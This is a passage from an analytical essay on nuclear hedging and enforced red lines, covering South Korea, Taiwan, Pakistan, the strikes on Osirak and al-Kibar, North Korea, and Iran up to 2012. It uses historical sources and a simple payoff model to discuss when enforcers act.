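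South Korea's ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong Choon, argued in October that the plant was too small to matter. American officials told him that in a year of uninterrupted work it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the kind dropped on Nagasaki. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating" and that Seoul might have to cancel if Washington insisted. Kissinger's advisers, who thought the refusals were partly bluff, recommended more pressure.

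In December, Lord and Miller (1975), in *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing*, proposed warning Seoul that going ahead would cost it $249 million in export credits for Kori II and could seriously affect all future nuclear cooperation. According to the memorandum, the State Department was divided over what to tell the allies. The bureau responsible for science wanted to say that South Korea might be trying to build a bomb as soon as possible, or might only want the ability to build one at short notice later. The other policy bureaus objected, because they were sure the plant was part of a weapons programme and thought it irrelevant when Seoul would use it. They gave South Korea no credit for possibly intending to stop short of a bomb, which is a bad sign for states that hedge.

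South Korea gave way within weeks. The main evidence for how the programme ended is a CIA report of June 1978, reviewed in Hayes and Moon's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. According to the summary in *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*, Park had authorized work towards a long-term nuclear option in late 1974. He ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the whole weapons programme that December. Burr dates the start of the programme to the early 1970s. Few South Korean records are available to settle the date or show how far Park meant to go.

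South Korea dropped the plant before it was built, so there was little to dismantle. The country kept its engineers and its growing civil industry, and Canada later built it a heavy-water power reactor, though not the research reactor. Time's *Radioactive Slips* reported that Kim Chul, who had headed the reprocessing project, still kept the only known copy of its blueprints on a shelf in his study. A South Korean newspaper estimated in 2016 that the country could arm itself in about a year and a half. Its nuclear industry is large, but its latency is fairly low because it has no enrichment or reprocessing.

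### Taiwan, stopped twice

In his foreword to Levite and Dalton, Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, names Taiwan as one of the cases in which the United States faced the threshold problem before Iran. Taiwan got further than South Korea, where Park was still trying to buy a reactor and a reprocessing plant. After China tested a bomb in 1964, Taiwan's military set up a nuclear research institute. Canada supplied it with a heavy-water research reactor of the same general type as the one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear explosion. The institute also began work on a small reprocessing laboratory.

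In 1976, after American officials became suspicious, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not reprocess spent fuel. Washington wasn't satisfied, and in 1977 it demanded that the institute close its reprocessing work and give up its plutonium. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it bought its power reactors and their fuel from the United States, had lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971, and had no other protector. It dismantled the laboratory but kept the research reactor and most of the people.

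About ten years later the institute started building new shielded rooms where it could have separated plutonium. The United States learned of this from Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and a CIA informant, who left for the United States in January 1988. Chiang, by then president, died the same month. The Americans pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the work, and Taiwan shut the reactor down and gave up its heavy water. Taiwan kept six American-supplied power reactors with their spent fuel, and many trained engineers, but had no means of separating plutonium or enriching uranium.

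Taiwan's leaders had good reason to believe the American threat in 1977, but they or their scientists later tried again. Presumably they thought they were less likely to be caught. As Debs and Monteiro's model of secret investment would predict, a state that gives in to a credible threat may still resume the work if it thinks it can do so undetected. The second attempt ended because the United States had an informant inside the programme.

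### Pakistan and the limits that moved

Pakistan was already building an enrichment plant at Kahuta when the United States tried to stop the project. The 1976 Symington Amendment barred aid to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that started enrichment for weapons, and President Carter suspended aid to Pakistan under it in 1979. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, by June of that year his administration no longer thought it could reverse the enrichment work, and set out to prevent a test and the transfer of technology to other countries. When an American envoy warned Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, of the danger from India, Shahi reportedly replied that the value of a nuclear capability lay in possessing it, not in using it.

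The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the route by which American weapons reached the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being. In 1981 the Reagan administration obtained a five-year waiver of the Symington Amendment, on condition that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a weapon. In about two years the United States had moved its threshold for cutting off aid from building an enrichment plant to exploding a device.

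The administration did try to draw a lower line in private. In 1982 it found Pakistani agents trying to buy metal hemispheres for a bomb. When General Vernon Walters confronted Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Zia admitted aloud that the information must be right, then denied everything in writing. Walters wondered whether Zia was ignorant of the facts or the "most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met". In November Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Reagan that there was overwhelming evidence that Zia was breaking his assurances. The next month Reagan told Zia that he must not assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or reprocess fuel without safeguards.

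The list left out enrichment, the route Pakistan was taking. In the summer of 1984 Zia told the American ambassador that he would not enrich uranium above 5 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, and Washington wanted the promise in writing. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, traces the argument over how to word the request. The Pentagon wanted to warn of the "gravest impact". Kenneth Adelman, head of the US arms control agency, wanted to state that aid would end. He argued that vaguer language might lead Zia to expect American aid even after he began stockpiling weapons.

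Reagan chose the vaguer option in his letter of 12 September 1984. He wrote that enrichment above 5 percent would have "the same significance" as the activities he had ruled out in 1982 and the same implications for the security relationship. He did not mention an end to aid. Zia replied in November that Pakistan would never make weapons-grade uranium and would do nothing to embarrass the administration, but he left out the 5 percent limit. Staff at the National Security Council found Zia's reply disappointing and wanted to press him for verifiable limits. Their memorandum, however, gave the enrichment limit as 3 percent. Michael Armacost, an under secretary of state, thought Zia's earlier commitment was good enough. In March 1985 the administration told Congress that it planned to supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

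Congress meanwhile sought a limit that the president could not interpret loosely. Senator John Glenn and others wanted him to certify that Pakistan neither possessed a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. The White House backed a weaker text, the Pressler Amendment of 1985, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its acquiring one. Pakistan could therefore enrich uranium to any level and collect every part of a bomb, as long as the president, who wanted the aid to continue, did not conclude that it possessed the bomb itself.

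Pakistan passed the 5 percent limit by 1986 at the latest. That June Adelman wrote that Zia "has lied to us again" and that Pakistan was enriching uranium to levels high enough for one or more devices. In July Prime Minister Mohammad Khan Junejo publicly affirmed the 5 percent commitment on a visit to Washington. A press report of that year, which The Black Vault reproduces from CIA files, disclosed Reagan's limit and put enrichment at Kahuta at 93.5 percent, so by then neither the limit nor the breach was much of a secret. In August 1987 Armacost told Zia that Kahuta had exceeded 90 percent. According to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), Zia laughed this off and said that the Americans would have to accept his word.

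| American limit | What Pakistan did | What Washington knew |
|---|---|---|
| No test (1981, 1982) | Respected it until 1998 | Had found a test site by 1981 |
| No assembled device (1982); no possession (Pressler, 1985) | Came close enough that the answer depended on the definition | Received a report in December 1985 of a finished weapon; judged in July 1986 that Pakistan had none |
| No enrichment above 5 percent (1984) | Passed it quietly and went on denying it | Knew by June 1986 |
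| No illegal purchases of American goods for a bomb (Solarz Amendment, 1985) | Its agents broke it | Had a conviction in court by December 1987 |
| No transfer of weapons technology (1982) | A. Q. Khan's network was supplying Iran by the late 1980s; how much the government approved is disputed | The public learned of it only in the 2000s |

The Reagan administration waived a penalty on Pakistan even after a criminal conviction. In July 1987 customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy special steel for centrifuges. The Solarz Amendment required the president to cut off aid to a government whose agents made such attempts, unless he waived the penalty. A jury convicted Pervez on 17 December, and on the same day Reagan certified to Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. In January 1988 he invoked the amendment and immediately waived the penalty.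 The White House explained that Pakistan still honoured "crucial nonproliferation criteria". Pakistan may have done so on testing, but not on enrichment.

### Why Washington looked away

The Afghan war gave Washington reasons not to enforce its limits on Pakistan's nuclear program. Cutting off aid would have endangered the supply line to the Afghan resistance. In 1985, CIA analysts thought a cutoff would lead Zia to reduce his help in Afghanistan and work harder on the bomb. In 1987, the State Department worried that any sign of a quarrel with Pakistan would weaken Reagan's position in talks with Moscow about a Soviet withdrawal.

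The administration therefore had a reason to remain officially unsure. The Wilson Center's documents show officials worrying that if the Pakistanis told the truth, Reagan could not certify and the aid would stop. American intelligence was good, and more of it would not have helped, because admitting what it knew would have forced Washington to stop the aid. In the previous section's model, the war in Afghanistan gave Washington more to lose by enforcing the limit, so the trigger point moved far above the red line.

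Publicity came to matter more than enrichment levels. Zia had promised not to "embarrass" Reagan, and in the spring of 1987 Assistant Secretary Richard Murphy warned that Zia was approaching a threshold he could not cross without blatantly breaking that promise. By then Pakistan had enriched uranium far past 5 percent. Murphy meant the point at which the breach would become too obvious to deny. Such a limit gives a state more reason to hide its program than to restrain it.

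Tough laws did not solve the problem. Representative James Leach complained that the Solarz Amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was virtually inevitable. If a very severe penalty also hurts the enforcer, it can be less likely to be imposed, and then it deters less than its severity suggests. Adelman still thought pressure could work, because the aid was worth too much for Zia to give up. He wanted to force Zia to make a clear choice between aid and enrichment above 5 percent, but nobody tried this, so the record can't show whether Adelman was right.

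Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush, who had earlier certified Pakistan, declined to do so again. Aid stopped, but Pakistan kept its nuclear programme. The Los Angeles Times (1990) put combined economic and military aid for the year just ended at $581 million, with another $564 million requested for 1991. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), Bush had concluded that Pakistan had developed a bomb. Washington had known about the weapons-grade uranium for years, however, and the timing suggests that the end of the war mattered at least as much as any further step Pakistan may have taken by 1990 that made certification impossible.

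### The three compared

South Korea and Taiwan believed the American threat and ended well short of a weapon. In both cases, Washington set the limit at the ability to produce plutonium, long before a finished bomb was in question, and was willing to risk the whole relationship. But Washington needed Pakistan's help, and Pakistan went past the stated limit on enrichment without announcing it.

Other differences may explain part of this. South Korea had not yet received its plant, so it had little to lose by giving it up, whereas Pakistan had spent years on Kahuta and faced an Indian neighbour that had already exploded a device. The Korean result also fits Bas and Coe's argument that deals are easiest early in a programme. Taiwan fits least well, since it believed the threat and still tried a second time. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, although the American papers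 on Pakistan mention the Afghan motive so often that its importance there is hard to doubt.

None of the three states settled just below the limit that Washington had named. South Korea and Taiwan had to retreat further below it, and Pakistan crossed it. Pakistan did stay just short of a nuclear test for years, a step that even a reluctant enforcer could not have ignored. It tested only in May 1998, after India had tested earlier that month.

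## Reactors bombed in Iraq and Syria, and spared in North Korea, 1981–2007

The United States could pressure South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan by threatening to withdraw support they wanted. Israel gave Iraq and Syria no support that it could withdraw. It could try to persuade or frighten their suppliers, and if that failed, it could live with their reactors or destroy them. It destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007. The United States considered bombing a reactor in North Korea in 1994 but did not, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons.

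### What Osirak could produce

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1970, but by 1971 it was considering a bomb because it feared that Israel had one. In the mid-1970s it asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. According to Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, France instead supplied a 70-megawatt research reactor and a small training reactor, together known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said publicly in September 1975 that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, whatever its declared purpose. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist who later defected, recalled in CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003) that the French asked how many nuclear physicists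 Iraq had and laughed when told there were three.

A research reactor of this kind is a poor source of plutonium because its chain reaction leaves few spare neutrons. The estimates Reiter collects of how much it could have made differ by a factor of eight. The last column below gives the time Iraq would have needed to collect 8 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity. These times are simple arithmetic, except for the Congressional Research Service's own estimate.

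| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Years to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | About 8 kg | 1 |
| France | About 4 kg | 2 |
| Iraq, late 1979 | About 2 kg | 4 |
| CIA, 1983 | About 1 kg | 8 |
| Congressional Research Service, 1981 | Not given | 10 to 30 |

These figures matter little unless Iraq could have evaded the inspectors, and much of the dispute is over whether it could. The CIA thought that extra uranium around the core could have raised the plutonium yield to 10 kilograms a year, more than Israel feared, but it strongly believed that Iraq would have found this hard to do without the IAEA or the French noticing. French technicians were to stay at the site until 1989 and reported daily. Reiter cites a calculation that diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods. The reactor would also have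 used up its fuel faster, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it.

Sceptics had some evidence. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, and a wartime blackout like the one it imposed in January 1981 would have made any cameras useless. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on during the gap in 1980 and that the IAEA afterwards accounted for all the fuel. But the case for the reactor's safety rests partly on detailed inspection rules that the IAEA and Iraq had not yet agreed when Israel attacked.

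The fresh fuel was a more direct danger. France had delivered about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 percent. It had wanted to send a new fuel enriched to only about 7 percent, but Iraq refused. In 1990 Iraq tried to turn its safeguarded fuel into a weapon, and failed.

### Israel's decision

Israel first asked France to cancel the sale of the reactor, then leaked alarming accounts of it to the press. On 6 April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor's core in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, where it awaited shipment. Unknown killers, whom most writers take to be Israeli agents, also murdered three of the project's scientists. None of this stopped the project. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official who recounts these events in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, says that Prime Minister Menachem Begin regarded Iraq as the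 most irresponsible of Israel's enemies after Libya.

Begin proposed a strike to his security cabinet on 14 October 1980. His deputy, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb or that a strike was worth the political damage. Begin overrode them. On 7 June 1981 eight F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in under two minutes, and a French technician was among those killed.

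Israel called the raid self-defence. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, it also argued that attacking a running reactor might have caused a meltdown. Israel's best chance to bomb was therefore before the reactor started, when Iraq had made no plutonium and nobody could know whether it would cheat. Bas and Coe's model predicts that an enforcer will wait until a bomb seems close. Israel struck long before that because a strike would soon become much more dangerous. The reactor's start date mattered more than Iraq's level of capability, and an Iraqi planner who watched only capability would have missed this.

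The reaction was hostile, but Israel faced few penalties. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council strongly condemned the attack and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. The Council noted the IAEA's testimony that Iraq had applied its safeguards satisfactorily, held that Iraq was entitled to redress, and asked Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under inspection. According to the Council's voting record, all fifteen members voted in favour, including the United States. The resolution imposed no sanctions, though the United States delayed some deliveries of F-16s for a few months.

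Begin then turned the raid into a policy, declaring that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against it. This became known as the Begin doctrine. It is imprecise as a red line because it depends on when a state begins to "develop" a weapon. The raid itself set a clearer and much stricter line, since Israel had bombed an inspected research reactor that had never run.

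### Did the strike delay an Iraqi bomb?

Supporters of the strike point out that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Dick Cheney, defence secretary in that war, thanked the pilots for making his job easier, and the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that the strike delayed Iraq's programme by up to fifteen years. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the strike Reiter considers the best argued, says it may have worked by forcing Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which used up resources and raised engineering problems that Iraq had not solved by 1991.

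Reiter answers that Tamsett overestimates what Iraq lost by putting the reactor's plutonium output at 25 kilograms a year, three times the Israeli estimate. He also thinks Tamsett underestimates what Iraq achieved afterwards. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a thousand. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran the programme, expected enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimates two bombs' worth by 1995. Iraq had also not finished designing the weapon, which would have delayed it with or without the reactor. So the absence of a bomb in 1991 is weak evidence that the strike delayed one.

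The Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Jafar and other Iraqi scientists after 2003. USC Dornsife quotes her description of Iraq's nuclear effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, says that Iraq meant Osirak to teach its scientists skills they would need if it later acquired a better reactor outside inspection. In September 1981, three months after the raid, Iraq set up a secret weapons programme with its own organisation, staff and budget. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the attack triggered a new covert programme but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. She accepts about half of Tamsett's argument but considers the growth in Iraq's effort more important.

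Saddam's behaviour fits her account. He had imprisoned Jafar, his leading nuclear physicist, before the raid. By September 1981 he had brought Jafar back and told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel without a deterrent.

Writers often illustrate the programme's growth after the raid by saying that it went from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Reiter cites Jafar's memoir and Hamza's CNN interview for these figures. Hamza was speaking from memory in the interview, six weeks before the American invasion of Iraq, which he supported. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who had also defected, called Hamza a "professional liar", and Albright, who had once written an article with Hamza, came to think that he exaggerated. +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes a different figure, 5,000 people, from a book by the journalist Bob Woodward.

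The numbers also measure different things. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that no separate weapons programme existed before June 1981, the 400 must have been working on something broader. The 7,000 presumably describes the programme near its peak, nine years later, by which time other motives, including a long war with Iran, could also have contributed to its growth. Growth of more than tenfold is believable, since the sources agree on the direction and roughly on the scale, but the numbers can't show how much of it the raid caused.

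The effect of Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak depends on what Iraq would have done if the reactor had been left alone. Ramberg cites captured Iraqi records in which Saddam told his aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel, so the ambition predated the raid. Reiter concedes that inspectors at Osirak might eventually have frustrated Saddam into starting a secret programme anyway, but argues that the raid probably brought it on sooner. Jeffrey Lewis, who checked Reiter's footnotes for the blog Arms Control Wonk (2005), thought Reiter was right. Richard Betts of Columbia University, quoted in Dawn, sees no evidence that the raid caused any delay. Hamza disagreed with all of them, saying that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the raid, but that the raid led to a programme that could have made six a year.

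Most of the evidence supports Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer. Israel's raid closed off a slow route to the bomb that foreigners were monitoring, and Iraq then turned to a secret programme. Ramberg estimates that this programme could have produced a weapon by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. But the argument that the raid worked has never depended only on its technical effect. The raid gave Israel ten years, and in the tenth Saddam's mistake of invading Kuwait led to inspectors entering Iraq, which Begin could not have foreseen.

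### The hidden reactor in Syria

A government that studied Iraq's experience could see that inspections would not protect a reactor from Israel. From about 2001, with North Korean help, Syria secretly built a reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in the eastern desert. It was a gas-graphite reactor, the type France had declined to sell to Iraq, and it closely resembled North Korea's at Yongbyon. The builders put up a plain outer building to hide its shape. Syria was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but did not tell the IAEA about the reactor.

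In early 2007 Israeli agents obtained photographs from inside the building, reportedly by copying the computer of a senior Syrian nuclear official visiting Vienna. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American analysts were sure the building held a reactor, but they had found no plant for separating plutonium and no sign of work on a weapon, so they expressed low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme. Bush later wrote that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country without a finding that it did. He proposed diplomacy backed by a threat of force, but Olmert refused.

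The United States and Israel had different thresholds for attacking Syria's reactor, as they later would for Iran. The United States wanted evidence of a weapons programme, whereas Israel was prepared to attack a reactor well suited to one. Michael Hayden, who then headed the CIA, said in 2008 that the reactor could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons within about a year of reaching full operation. Israel wanted to act before the reactor started, as it had with Osirak, and its aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

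At the time, neither government said what had happened. Israel's military censor kept the story out of the Israeli press. Syria announced that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions on empty land. Within weeks it had cleared the wreckage, and it later put up another building on the site. The silence suited both governments. Syria had missiles that could reach Israeli cities, and Israeli leaders reasoned that President Bashar al-Assad would feel less need to use them if he could deny having lost anything. The United States published its evidence in April 2008, but Israel did not admit the strike until March 2018.

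The secrecy that had protected the reactor made it hard for Syria to complain after the strike. Iraq had won a unanimous Security Council condemnation of Israel because the IAEA could vouch for Osirak. Syria could not ask the Council for redress over a building it claimed was not a reactor. It told the IAEA that the building was on an ordinary military site and blamed Israeli munitions for the uranium particles inspectors found there in June 2008. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June its board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

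Syria did not rebuild. Ramberg attributes this to a lack of scientific capacity. Braut-Hegghammer's brief gives a more general reason, that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may find the cost of starting again unacceptable and may struggle to find a supplier. Iraq lost a reactor but kept engineers and a leader prepared to fund another route, while Syria had imported its reactor almost whole. After 2007 foreign intelligence agencies were also watching Syria closely, and from 2011 its government was fighting a civil war. All of these factors discouraged rebuilding, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The IAEA continued to investigate, and in September 2025 it reported that samples from one of three other places with suspected links to the reactor contained processed uranium.

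### North Korea and the guns facing Seoul

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. They soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. In May 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the Yongbyon reactor without letting the IAEA take the measurements that would have revealed how much plutonium it had made. Washington had warned that it would seek sanctions if this happened. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war.

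The rods held enough plutonium for about five or six bombs. William Perry, the American defence secretary, had a plan to destroy the plant where North Korea would separate it, and thought the strike would succeed. He did not recommend the strike because it might start a war. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, warning against following Israel's example: "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south." Seoul lies about 50 kilometres from the border, and part of the city is within range of North Korean artillery. In May 1994 Perry and his commanders told President Clinton that a new Korean war could cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months.

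Clinton was discussing whether to send more troops when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang with an offer of a freeze. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut the reactor and left the rods in sealed storage under inspection. In return it was to receive fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material. It stayed one step short of separating the plutonium for eight years. No other state in this section came as close to stopping openly just below a line. The deal explains this at least as well as the threat does, since it rewarded North Korea for stopping there.

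Braut-Hegghammer's brief cites those years as evidence that engagement restrains a state better than isolation does. That seems true of plutonium, which North Korea stopped producing while inspectors were watching. But from the late 1990s it was also buying centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's Pakistani network, out of the inspectors' sight.

The Bush administration confronted North Korea over enrichment in October 2002, and fuel oil shipments to the country stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. During 2003 it restarted the Yongbyon reactor and separated the plutonium from the spent fuel rods. Clinton's officials had treated separating the plutonium as a step that might lead to a strike. Bush's officials avoided stating a red line, and their forces were busy invading Iraq. Once North Korea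 had moved the rods, bombing Yongbyon would no longer destroy the plutonium. North Korean state media said the Iraq war showed that submitting to inspection could lead to an invasion rather than prevent one.

In February 2005 North Korea declared that it had nuclear weapons, and on 9 October 2006 it tested one. The Security Council imposed sanctions. On the day of the test, Bush said he would hold North Korea fully accountable if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to other states or to terrorists. The American limit had moved from separating plutonium to exporting weapons or material, much as it had moved for Pakistan in the 1980s. North Korea was already helping Syria build its reactor at al-Kibar. The United States kept negotiating after it learned of this, and in October 2008 it took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

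In the model, an enforcer attacks only when the programme has exceeded the red line by enough to outweigh the losses from a war. Israel lost no aircraft over Iraq and correctly judged that Syria would not retaliate. A war in Korea would have been so destructive that even a finished weapon may not have triggered an attack, and a state in that position gains nothing by stopping short of one. American leaders did not say this openly in 1994, and North Korea could not be sure of it. North Korea took twelve years to go from unloading the fuel rods to testing a weapon, and each step that Washington left unpunished gave it a little more evidence that it would not be attacked.

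### Hiding instead of stopping

None of these cases is a clear test of whether hedging prevents attack. Israel never told Iraq what level of capability it would accept, and it bombed Osirak while Iraq was still far from a weapon and formally in compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Syria was not displaying an option to build nuclear weapons or using one to bargain. The Iraqi and Syrian cases show that a state with little nuclear capability may still be attacked if the enforcer expects that capability to rise suddenly, as it does when a reactor starts.

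Iraq responded to the raid by hiding its nuclear programme. Jafar advised Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and learn how to deceive the inspectors, because leaving would confirm everyone's suspicions. Inspectors could then report truthfully that Israel had destroyed Osirak, while the real work went on elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, mask the plants' heat, and build outer walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the structure standing. Because of this concealment, American bombing in 1991 missed much of the programme, which inspectors found and dismantled after the war.

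Reiter argues that Iran and North Korea drew the same lesson. In *Osirak Redux?*, Raas and Long (2007) judged Iran's nuclear complex a much harder target than Osirak had been, and Iran was by then working on an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Dispersal and burial, unlike secrecy, do not conflict with open hedging, because they make a strike less effective even when the enforcer knows exactly where to aim.

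In the model, suppose again that a finished weapon is worth 100 points to a state and that the state loses an extra 40 if it is struck. If the state knows the trigger is 60, hiding its programme, like openly crossing the line, is better than staying just below it only when the chance of a strike is below about 29 percent. If the state knows only that the trigger lies between 20 and 100, its best open choice is worth much less, and hiding is better whenever the chance of discovery is below about 56 percent. An enforcer that keeps its trigger vague, or strikes at a surprisingly low level, therefore makes open programmes smaller but also gives states a reason to hide them. Braut-Hegghammer found roughly this in Iraq.

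Hiding has drawbacks that these numbers don't measure. A hidden programme cannot deter anyone or win concessions, because both effects, as Fuhrmann and Volpe describe them, depend on the other side knowing about it. It must also stay small and often go without visible protection. Syria left al-Kibar without air defences of its own, presumably because missile batteries around an empty-looking building in the desert would have drawn attention. If the programme is discovered, the state also has a harder time justifying it. Levite and Dalton note that an openly hedging state can use its cooperation with inspectors to argue that it reached the threshold legitimately, an argument Syria could not make.

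The discoveries in Iraq also made secret nuclear work riskier for other states. Until 1991 inspectors had mostly checked the sites that governments declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for additional agreements that give inspectors wider access and more information, so that they can look for undeclared work. Commercial satellites have also made large construction sites harder to hide. A state that would have gained by hiding its programme in 1981 might now do better to keep its centrifuges in the open, as long as it believes that its enemies will leave an open programme alone.

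## Iran under stated limits, 2003–2023

In September 2012 Israel's prime minister told the UN General Assembly at what point Iran's uranium enrichment had to stop. Iran then knew roughly where the limit lay, whereas most hedging states have had to guess. Outsiders, who usually have to guess how close a state is to such a limit, could follow Iran's progress over the next year because the IAEA reported its stock of enriched uranium every three months. By 2012 Iran had also spent nine years deciding which parts of a weapons effort it could risk keeping.

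### The halt of 2003

From the late 1990s Iran ran a secret weapons programme, later known as the Amad Plan, under the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. In March 2003 the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq over weapons Iraq turned out not to have. That October Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment, and at about the same time it closed the Amad Plan. In December it signed an additional agreement on inspections, which it applied until February 2006.

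American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, mainly because of international pressure. However, the IAEA's quarterly report of November 2012, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, describes a structured programme before the end of 2003, some activities that continued afterwards, and some that might still have been under way. It also describes satellite images of Iran scraping away earth and demolishing buildings at Parchin, a military site where other governments said it had tested explosives for a weapon. Iran denied the claim and would not let inspectors in.

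Fear of invasion may not have been Iran's only motive for halting its bomb programme. The Americans had just removed Saddam Hussein, who had fought Iran for eight years and used chemical weapons against it. Within a few weeks Iran lost its best reason for wanting a bomb and gained a reason to fear being caught with a bomb programme, so the timing of the halt can't show how much each contributed. Ali Shamkhani, defence minister at the time, said in October 2025 that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s, according to *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*, published by INSS, an Israeli security institute. His remark expresses regret but doesn't explain why the government stopped.

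In 2003 Iran stopped or hid work that made sense only for a weapon and kept work that it could describe as civilian. It was not adjusting to a stated limit, because nobody had named one. Levite and Dalton allow for states that settle on threshold status only after changing course, and Iran seems to be one of them.

Iran resumed uranium enrichment in 2006. From July of that year the UN Security Council ordered it to stop, in effect a limit of zero, and backed the order with sanctions but not with a threat of force. In February 2010 Iran began enriching some uranium to 20 percent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. By November 2012 it had also made 7,611 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to at most 5 percent. A stated and legally binding limit had therefore failed for six years before Israel tried a different one.

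### Netanyahu's line

In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, Netanyahu (2012) explained why he wanted the limit on enrichment rather than on weapon design. He said Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, which intelligence agencies might never find. Enrichment took thousands of centrifuges in large plants, which he described as visible and "still vulnerable", so an enforcer could both check and enforce a limit on it.

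He then held up a cartoonish drawing of a bomb and divided enrichment into low, medium and high stages. He said Iran had finished the first stage and was 70 percent of the way to a bomb's worth of material. He drew his red line before the end of the second stage, which The Forward's *Netanyahu Calls for Clear Red Line on Iran* (2012) puts at 90 percent. Both percentages are close to the shares of enrichment work given earlier for uranium enriched to 5 and 20 percent.

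Netanyahu did not give his line in kilograms. The Arms Control Association's *The November 2012 IAEA Report on Iran and Its Implications* (2012) estimated that Iran would need 220 to 250 kilograms of 20 percent material to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and Netanyahu's timetable implies a similar amount. He said that Iran would finish the second stage by spring 2013, or by that summer at the latest. Iran had about 117 kilograms in August 2012 and was adding about 16 a month, so if it used none of this as reactor fuel, it would pass 220 in March 2013 and 250 around the end of April.

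All these weights are for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges, which is about two-thirds uranium by weight. Some published figures look smaller because they count only the uranium. On that basis, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, expected Iran to have 155 kilograms by July 2013, which is about 230 kilograms of gas.

Netanyahu also said, "I believe that faced with a clear red line, Iran will back down." The United States did not adopt his line, and Obama kept his own, against Iran obtaining a nuclear weapon.

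### The stock beneath the line

Iran could limit its stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent without stopping its centrifuges. A plant at Isfahan turned some of the gas into a solid oxide for reactor fuel. Centrifuges can't enrich the oxide. Iran could have changed it back into gas, but that would have taken time, and inspectors would probably have noticed.

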